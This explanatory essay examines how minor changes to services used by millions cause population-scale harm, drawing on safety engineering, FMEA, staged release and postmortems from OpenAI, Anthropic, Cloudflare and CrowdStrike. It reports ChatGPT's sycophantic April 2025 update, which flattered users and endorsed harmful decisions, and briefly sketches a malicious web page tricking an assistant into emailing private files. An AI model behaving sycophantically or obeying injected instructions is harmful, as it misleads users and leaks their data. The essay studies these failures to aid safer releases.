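# Small changes in systems used by millions: hazards at the scale of populations

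## What counts as a small change, and what a hazard is

Engineers at large online services constantly retrain models, adjust weights in ranking formulas and edit configuration files, and most of these changes go unnoticed outside the company. But when hundreds of millions of people use a service, a change that looked minor to its makers can harm a great many users before anyone reverses it. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its review of an update to the AI assistant ChatGPT. The update, released in late April 2025, made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, did not announce it in advance, and began to withdraw it within days.

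### Three senses of "small"

A change can be small in engineering effort. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for safety engineers, give an aviation example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. The computer that controls an aircraft's wing flaps signals to other systems whether the flaps are extended. Engineers can compute that signal from the position of the flaps or from the position of the lever in the cockpit. Suppose that late in development they switch from the flaps to the lever to fix another problem. The edit takes only a few lines of code, and the document that specifies the signal's format stays the same, so nobody has a formal reason to warn the teams whose systems use the signal. But flaps can take five to ten seconds to reach their position, and after a hydraulic failure they may not move at all, while the signal already reads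 "extended". Every system that depends on the signal then works from wrong information. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the designers of the receiving systems have to judge such a change, because the engineers who made it cannot see its effects.

A change can also be small in its average effect per user. A new ranking weight in a video app might keep users awake one minute longer each night. Hardly anyone would notice, but across 300 million users the loss would total five million hours of sleep a night. It is debatable whether that total is a serious harm, since no single person has lost anything worth complaining about. It would be worse if one user in 100 lost 100 minutes and the rest lost nothing, because three million people would then be sleeping badly, even though the average loss would still be one minute.

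Finally, a change can be small in the share of users it harms. If an assistant gives one user in 10,000 a dangerous answer about medicines after an update, 50,000 people receive such an answer in a service with 500 million users. If the service had only 5,000 users, the fault would more likely than not reach nobody, and the developers could still believe the update was sound.

### Components, losses, hazards and emergent effects

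A component is a part that engineers can specify and test on its own, such as a model, a classifier that screens messages, a service, or a reward signal (the score used in training to steer a model towards some answers and away from others). A system is a set of components that act together towards some goal. The analyst decides where the system ends, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. For an AI assistant, this includes much more than the model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that hazards can come from events and interactions in the system around a model, however much researchers learn about the processes inside it.

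A loss is an outcome that those with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, a leak of private information or an outage. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city is nearby and the wind blows towards it. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over whether a city is nearby. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard also has to be a state that the designers never want to occur. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because aircraft are built to fly.

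For an AI assistant, the loss might be a suicide, the hazard an assistant that affirms whatever a user proposes, and the outside condition a user in crisis with nobody else to talk to. The company does not control who is in crisis. A trial with a few hundred volunteers may include no such person, but among hundreds of millions of users there is always at least one, and usually many. Scale therefore multiplies a harm and also makes the "worst case" in the definition of a hazard an everyday occurrence.

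An emergent effect arises from interactions between parts or between users, so nobody can find it by inspecting any one of them. Leveson and Thomas observe that if every airline picked the timetable that suited it best, the airlines might all try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon. No single timetable would show the congestion, even though each made sense on its own.

### Reliability and safety

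Reliability and safety are different properties, though people often treat them as one. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it stays out of hazardous states. Confusing the two may do little harm with a simple machine, which mostly becomes dangerous when something in it breaks. But Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which systems became dangerous even though nothing broke.

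One example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. A car parked on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the devices worked as their makers intended and the cars would not start on arrival. Because the cars all carried the same device, they all failed together, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks came.

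The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was more expensive. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Engineers knew the sensors would produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not include this, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. On Leveson and Thomas's account, the software took the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, but a scheduling decision that took little engineering effort meant the software was already running when the legs unfolded.

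A system can also stay safe when one of its parts fails. Old railway signals were weighted so that the arm dropped to "stop" if the control cable broke. Making each component more reliable can therefore leave a system as dangerous as before.

### How failure mode and effects analysis works

Much of established risk analysis nevertheless starts from a system's parts. The best-known method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), developed around hardware, and the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) expressly excluded software. Since then, FMEA has expanded, and the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) includes examples for software and services. The starting question is still how an item or a process might fail to perform its function.

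Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the procedure in seven steps. Analysts list the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and the ways each can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode they record the effect, the cause and the controls that might reveal the fault. They rate the effect for severity, the cause for likelihood and the controls for detection, each from 1 to 10. On the usual scale, a high detection score means the fault is hard to detect (*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration*, 2025). Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, and the team works out remedies for the highest numbers first.

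An invented row for a content recommender, laid out much like the rows that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, filled in for an image generator, could look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep posts that promote self-harm out of users' feeds | The filter lets some of these posts through because its threshold is too loose | A vulnerable user sees a post that promotes self-harm | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |

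The severity is 9 because a life may be at stake. The detection score of 6 assumes that the company learns of missed posts mainly when users report them. The likelihood of 4 stands for one user in 10,000 each month. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) ranks frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 from 2 to 4 out of 10. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) labels its lowest class, for anything rarer than one in 10,000, "failure unlikely". That label is sensible for a product that sells in the thousands. In a service with 500 million users, a likelihood of 4 means that the failure affects 50,000 people a month, and the table has no column for the number of users.

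Multiplying the scores can also rank a nuisance above a serious harm. Suppose the recommender also shows one user in 20 posts in a language the user cannot read. With a severity of 4, a likelihood of 9 and a detection score of 7, this problem gets a priority number of 252 and ranks above the self-harm posts. Engineers know about this weakness. A draft of NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* requires corrective action for any failure mode that could cause serious injury or death, whatever its priority number, and the IEC standard offers other ways to calculate the number. A company could also redraw the likelihood scale to suit its user base.

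Better scales still need good estimates. Leveson and Thomas cite the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, which had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

The harder problem is that the form starts from failure, so it gives an analyst no reason to consider harm that occurs when everything works. Suppose the filter removes every post that promotes self-harm, and the ranking model correctly ranks posts by their similarity to those a user has lingered on. A teenager who is feeling low lingers on sad posts, gets more of them, and after some weeks sees little else. Each post is within the rules and both components meet their specifications, so the analyst has no failure mode to write down.

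The analysis also misses combinations of failures. Under NASA's draft, analysts assume that all inputs are within specification and that failure modes "occur one at a time". The draft treats the analysis as a living document, to be updated when, for example, the functional block diagram changes. That diagram shows a system's parts and what passes between them, so a new ranking weight doesn't alter it.

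The form also doesn't lead analysts to follow how people respond to the system and how the system then responds to them. Several of the 30 industry practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed noticed this gap. This was their first impression after an introduction of about five minutes, but it agrees with *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). That paper contrasts the part-by-part approach of FMEA with STPA, a newer method that starts from losses and hazards and traces interactions and feedback.

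Analysts using FMEA are free to define functions more broadly. If the function were "recommend posts without deepening a user's distress", the teenager's feed would count as a failure and get its own row. A skilled team may well do this, but it would have to think of the harm first and write the function to fit. A systematic method is valuable because it leads people to harms they had not thought of. FMEA does this for faults such as a loose threshold, and the row above would give engineers a good reason to test the filter before release.

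### A/B tests and staged release

Software companies rely at least as much on trying a change out as on analysing it beforehand. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. Because the choice is random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck suggests that the change caused it. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users once a model has passed its safety checks, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests measure the whole product in real use, including interactions between its components, which inspecting the components cannot do. But the company sees only what it has chosen to record, and mostly as averages. If 50,000 users get a version that harms one in 10,000, about five people are harmed, and their ratings barely change the average.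 The comparison can also miss effects that spread between users. For example, when video makers adapt to a new ranking rule, people still on the old version see the adapted videos as well.

A staged release limits how many people a bad version reaches. The company gives the change to a growing share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, then 10, then everyone, watches for harm along the way, and can withdraw the change. In a very large service, even the first step can reach many people, since 1 per cent of 500 million users is 5 million, and a harm to one in 10,000 of them affects 500. Staging helps only if the harm appears before the next step, in a signal that somebody is watching, and if the company can withdraw the change quickly. OpenAI began the rollout of its April 2025 update on a Thursday and completed it on the Friday, so most of the monitoring happened after everyone had the new version,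 and the full return to the old one took about 24 hours.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Incident reports establish that a harm happened and how the company explains it. They cannot show how often changes fail, because companies choose what to publish and seldom write up the changes that went well. Theory can show when checks on components will inevitably miss an effect, and statistics can show how many users a test needs before a rare harm is likely to appear. A controlled experiment on a large group is the best way to measure the size of an average effect and determine whether the change caused it. To find out how often an AI assistant misbehaves in ordinary use, researchers have to count instances in real conversations or in replays of them. Trials of hazard analysis test whether analysts who follow a given method find dangers that others overlook. The record of release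 practice and law shows what companies do before and after a change, and what regulators can require them to do.

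## Incident reports: small changes that went wrong

When a large online service fails, the company that runs it often publishes a postmortem, an account of what its engineers changed, what went wrong and how they fixed it. Most postmortems are about outages, but AI developers now also write them about changes in a model's behavior, which are harder to notice and explain.

### Reward signals and the manner of ChatGPT

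GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice OpenAI published on 29 April. Three days later, OpenAI published a longer review of how the sycophantic update came about.

OpenAI's engineers produce an update by testing many minor adjustments to the training process separately, combining them in one model and evaluating that model for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which makes answers with high reward scores more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which represent aims such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers weight each signal, so adding a new one can reduce the influence of the older ones.

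The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal could also reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

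Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the old reward signals score a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one. Three changes to the training each shift the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery. With only one of these changes, the candid answer still scores 1.8 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher, so training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation, but called it an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much each contributed.

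OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. No evaluation that counted towards a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and its published model guidelines discouraged it. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not yet led to a test that updates had to pass.

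OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly tested whether malicious users could do direct harm with a model, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Most of these tests did not apply to an assistant that encourages bad decisions, because it harms users without bad intentions.

In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the measures OpenAI used in the test included thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. If users rewarded flattery, it would have raised the model's score in both training and the test.

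Only the expert testers, OpenAI employees who talk to each new model at length before launch, noticed that something was wrong. Some of them said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI went with its good figures over the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

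By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, as a quick fix. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and all users had it back on Tuesday. The trouble may have started before this update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), but the company's review covers only the final one.

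OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed. The 500 million figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, and most of them may have noticed nothing worse than an irritating tone. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine. Cases like this matter most, but nobody has published a count of them.

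A later and mostly harmless episode gives better evidence of how a reward signal can affect behaviour far from its target. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit its models had of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for that style. When engineers compared answers to the same tasks, they found that the reward tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

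The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations in which users had not chosen the personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks a loop then strengthened the habit: training rewarded answers that mentioned goblins, the model wrote more such answers, and some of its answers became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its training started before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. Testing the reward only on Nerdy conversations would have missed the spread to other conversations and later models. The reward happened to favour goblins, but it could have favoured something harmful, such as overconfident medical advice.

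On 29 October 2026, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's tone again, and this time it measured some of the side effects. It updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for users on the free and Go plans, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a test of health questions, from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder version of that test, and from 51.73 to 48.68 on a mental health test. The new mental health score had a standard error of about 0.97 points, so if the old score was about as precise, chance is unlikely to explain the three-point drop. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of how much the model flattered users before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how large the benefit was.

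### Quiet losses of quality in Claude

Engineers can also make an assistant worse without retraining the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. Anthropic serves its assistant, Claude, to millions of users from three kinds of hardware and aims for equally good answers from all of them.

The first fault concerned the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a much longer context window, and from 5 August a bug sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers. The misrouted requests got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and inadvertently sent many more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour,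 on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the initial share. The load-balancing change would have been safe if every server had handled ordinary requests equally well, but because of the earlier bug, some handled them worse.

The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. People who send many requests have many chances to encounter a rare fault. If 1 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 of them would have a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. In practice, once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

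This difference between requests and users matters when a company describes a fault. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a status notice from early September in which Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of most of August, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that nearly a third of Claude Code users had encountered the fault.

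The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One was a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other began when engineers tried to improve the code that selects each next word. In December 2024 they had added a workaround because this code sometimes dropped the most probable word. They now believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

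Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but at first their complaints looked like normal feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. They corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last outside platform on 18 September.

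The following spring, Claude Code got worse again for other reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes in unusual detail three changes that had each seemed reasonable.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. At the higher setting the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and internal tests suggested that the lower setting would reduce quality only slightly on most tasks. There was no bug, but many users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Users could still choose the higher setting, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

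The change of 26 March contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and computing costs. Instead it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole product, and trial use by employees. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for a while, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

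During the investigation, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code. The newer one, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it could also see related code from other parts of the system, while Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug, and the investigators already knew the code had a fault. Still, the result fits the explanation that the fault lay in how several parts worked together.

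Finally, on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the instruction lowered scores by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. With many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, and Anthropic did not say how many it ran or how precise they were. But the drop appeared in two models, and removing a single line is a much more direct test of cause than anything OpenAI reported about the GPT-4o update.

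Because the three changes reached different users at different times, they looked to outsiders like one vague decline. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed the problem was on their end.

### Configuration files that crashed machines

The assistants in these cases kept answering, but less well. Outages are easier to trace because a crash happens at a definite time and can often be tied to a specific line of code. They also show how an edit that takes little engineering effort can affect other parts of a system that depend on the edited code.

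Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects the traffic of many websites. On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions in a database to make it more secure and reliable. The change let users see details of tables that they already had the right to use. According to Cloudflare (2025), another program queried this database every five minutes to build a file for the company's bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor to a website is a person or an automated program. The file lists the features, or traits, that the model uses. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that it would only return columns from one database, so the query did not specify which. After the change, it also returned the columns of a second database, and the file filled up with duplicates.

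The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the number the model used, which was about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and because nobody had written code to handle that case, the program that passes on customers' traffic crashed. Visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. An older version of the program did not crash, but with it the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away real people.

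Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so the program, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it queried an updated part of the database and a good one when it queried an old part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. This looked so unlike an internal error that engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. An automated test had raised the alarm at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop new files from going out until 14:24. They then sent out an older file, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30. Everything worked normally by 17:06.

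CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024 also began with a file that the company regarded as data. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can see most of what a computer is doing, and regularly sends that software small files describing new patterns of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of pattern introduced that February was defined with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.

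The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. All twelve automated test cases also used a wildcard there. The new type passed a stress test in March, and CrowdStrike released four patterns of that type in March and April without trouble. On 19 July it released one that required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks each file before release approved it, because that program also used the definition with 21 fields. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

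According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file because of the stress test in March, its trust in the checking program and the earlier releases that had gone well. None of this was evidence about the 21st field, since neither the stress test nor the earlier patterns had used it. CrowdStrike sent pattern files to everyone at once, although it released new versions of the software itself in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind.

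CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reported that the outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. The fix, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, was to start a machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that over 97 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about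 99 per cent on 29 July.

Both outages were common-cause failures, in which many units fail at once because they share a part. A thousand separate security products would have had more bugs in total, but would not have crashed 8.5 million machines within about an hour.

### How the cases compare

The table takes one change from each of Anthropic's two postmortems, and leaves out the goblins and the update to GPT-6 Luna.

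| Case | Change | Assumption that failed | Reach | Time until withdrawal or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Several training changes, including a reward from users' ratings | Changes that look good separately are good together | The GPT-4o service in ChatGPT, within two days | 5 days |
| Claude, August 2025 | Routine load balancing | Every server handles ordinary requests equally well | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 6 days, and 30 days for the underlying bug |
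| Claude Code, March 2026 | Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | The deletion happens once | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | 15 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | The query returns columns from one database | Most of the network's core traffic | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A new attack pattern | The software supplies all 21 values | 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes, then days to revive the machines |

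The companies dealt with the crashes in hours and with the changes in behaviour in days or weeks. This is partly because a crash is obvious, while a worse answer resembles the bad answers every assistant sometimes gives. Sycophancy is even harder to detect from ratings, because the people it affects may like it. However, a fault in an online assistant is easier to reverse, because the company controls the servers. OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone in a day, whereas CrowdStrike's customers were left with crashed machines that a corrected file could no longer fix.

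The tests also tended to rely on the same assumption as the change. CrowdStrike's checking program used the definition that contained the error, and its test cases did not exercise the field involved in the failure. OpenAI trained a model on users' ratings, then judged it partly by users' ratings. More tests of the same kind would have made both companies more confident without making the releases safer. Tests that did not depend on the assumption would have helped. For example, CrowdStrike could have loaded the file on a few real machines, and OpenAI could have measured sycophancy directly.

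### Why postmortems give no failure rate

We can't judge from these cases how often testing works. Most of the changes had passed their tests, but changes that fail a test seldom reach the public, so they seldom become incidents. The evaluations that missed the sycophantic update may have stopped worse updates, and OpenAI would have had little reason to write about those.

The companies also write these accounts themselves, often within days and while customers are angry, and their explanations can change considerably. In its first notice, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025) criticised that notice as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer review, which added the weakened reward signal and the warnings from testers. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the checking program and did not mention the missing 21st value.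 Two weeks later, it listed six shortcomings.

Even a frank incident report can leave questions unanswered. Cloudflare says that the feature file doubled in size, but doubling the usual 60 features gives only 120, well under the limit of 200. Either the file more than tripled, or the usual number of features was higher than the company says. This hardly matters for the main explanation, which the recovery supports, since the network worked again once engineers put an old file back. For the GPT-4o update, restoring the old model showed that something in the new one was at fault, but not which change was responsible, and outsiders have no way to check.

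Hindsight also makes the testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off look like a clear warning, but its value depends on how often testers say such things about models that turn out to be fine. Suppose that 5 out of 100 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 38 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 42 updates that made them uneasy, or roughly one in ten, would be harmful. Delaying all 42 might still be right if the harm is serious enough, but that decision differs from the one the review seems to describe, in which the testers were right and the figures were wrong. Judging it would require the testers' remarks on all the other updates, which OpenAI has not published.

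Calculating a failure rate would likewise require the total number of changes, including the thousands that caused no trouble. Cloudflare's program builds a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. One disastrous episode among that many files is consistent with a very low failure rate, but also with one much too high for a network that so many websites depend on. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but each combined many minor adjustments, so the failure rate is quite different depending on whether one counts updates or adjustments.

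Public attention also influences which changes companies explain. By 28 April 2026, people were sharing the instruction about goblins that OpenAI had added to its programming tool, as a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) shows. OpenAI published its account of the goblins the next day. People notice a funny habit quickly, but they might miss a slight decline in the quality of answers about, for example, tenancy law, even if it cost more people more money.

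Harmful changes can therefore be missing from the record as well as harmless ones. Anthropic's routing bug had affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks before the load-balancing change increased that share twentyfold. Without that change, complaints about the bug might never have stood out from the usual ones, and Anthropic might not have investigated.

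## Theory: why checking parts misses effects of the whole

Most of the changes in the incident reports had passed their tests. Even a thorough check of every part can miss harm that arises when changes interact, a system's output alters its next input, parts share a cause of failure, errors reach many users at once, or slight effects add up over time.

### Interaction

Suppose one team gives an AI assistant access to a user's private files, and another team lets it send email without asking for confirmation. With file access alone, a malicious web page might trick the assistant into drafting an email full of private documents, but the user would see the draft and delete it. With automatic email alone, the page might trick the assistant into sending an email, but the assistant would have nothing private to include. With both changes, the same trick would make the assistant send the private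 documents before the user notices.

If one change alone does harm *a*, a second alone does harm *b*, and the two together do extra harm *c*, the total harm is *a* + *b* + *c*. Testing each change separately measures *a* and *b*, which may both be zero, but not *c*. Ten changes form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and testing each change separately covers none of them.

These numbers often overstate the problem. Most pairs of changes probably don't interact, and a company that ships ten changes as a single update can test that combination, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Untested combinations matter more when changes reach users independently. If a service with 500 million users runs ten A/B tests at once, and each gives half the users a new feature, 1,024 versions of the product are in use, each with about 490,000 users.

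Engineers can try every pair of ten features in all four arrangements of on and off with six well-chosen versions, instead of testing all 1,024 combinations. This is an efficient way to find a crash. It works less well for a slight harm, which takes many users to detect, and it can miss a harm that occurs only when three changes are combined.

### Feedback

Feedback occurs when a system's output changes its next input. For instance, ChatGPT's users rated its answers, and OpenAI used the ratings to train the model that wrote later answers. The importance of a feedback loop depends on its gain, the proportion of an effect that is passed on each time around the loop.

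Suppose an update makes an assistant one point more flattering on some scale. Users like this, so the next round of training adds g points, the round after that adds g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g), which is two points when g is 0.5 and ten points when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the flattery keeps growing until something outside this feedback loop stops it. A test before the first release would show a one-point increase in every case.

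A loop can also dampen a change. If users tire of flattery and start to mark it down, the gain is negative. With a gain of −0.5, the assistant ends up only two-thirds of a point more flattering. So engineers can know that a loop exists without knowing whether it makes things worse.

Users' views can also be part of the loop. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a user's next question may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. They draw on research into social media, where people choose posts that suit their views, the posts may change those views, and the new views guide the next choice. Other experiences can weaken this process, so it does not always escalate. A fixed set of test questions cannot reveal this loop, because the questions stay the same whatever the model answers.

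### Common cause

Engineers often guard against failure by installing two parts where one would do. If each part fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. But suppose that 10 per cent of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. With p for the failure rate of each part and β for the shared proportion, the chance of a double failure is

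βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or about one in 10,000. The pair fails a hundred times as often as the simple calculation suggests, and a third part with the same weakness would hardly help. Tests of each part alone would find the same failure rate, one in 1,000, whether or not the parts shared a cause.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were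 right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The basic finding held up when the experiment was repeated with AI systems in place of the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if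 the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how safe the groups were.

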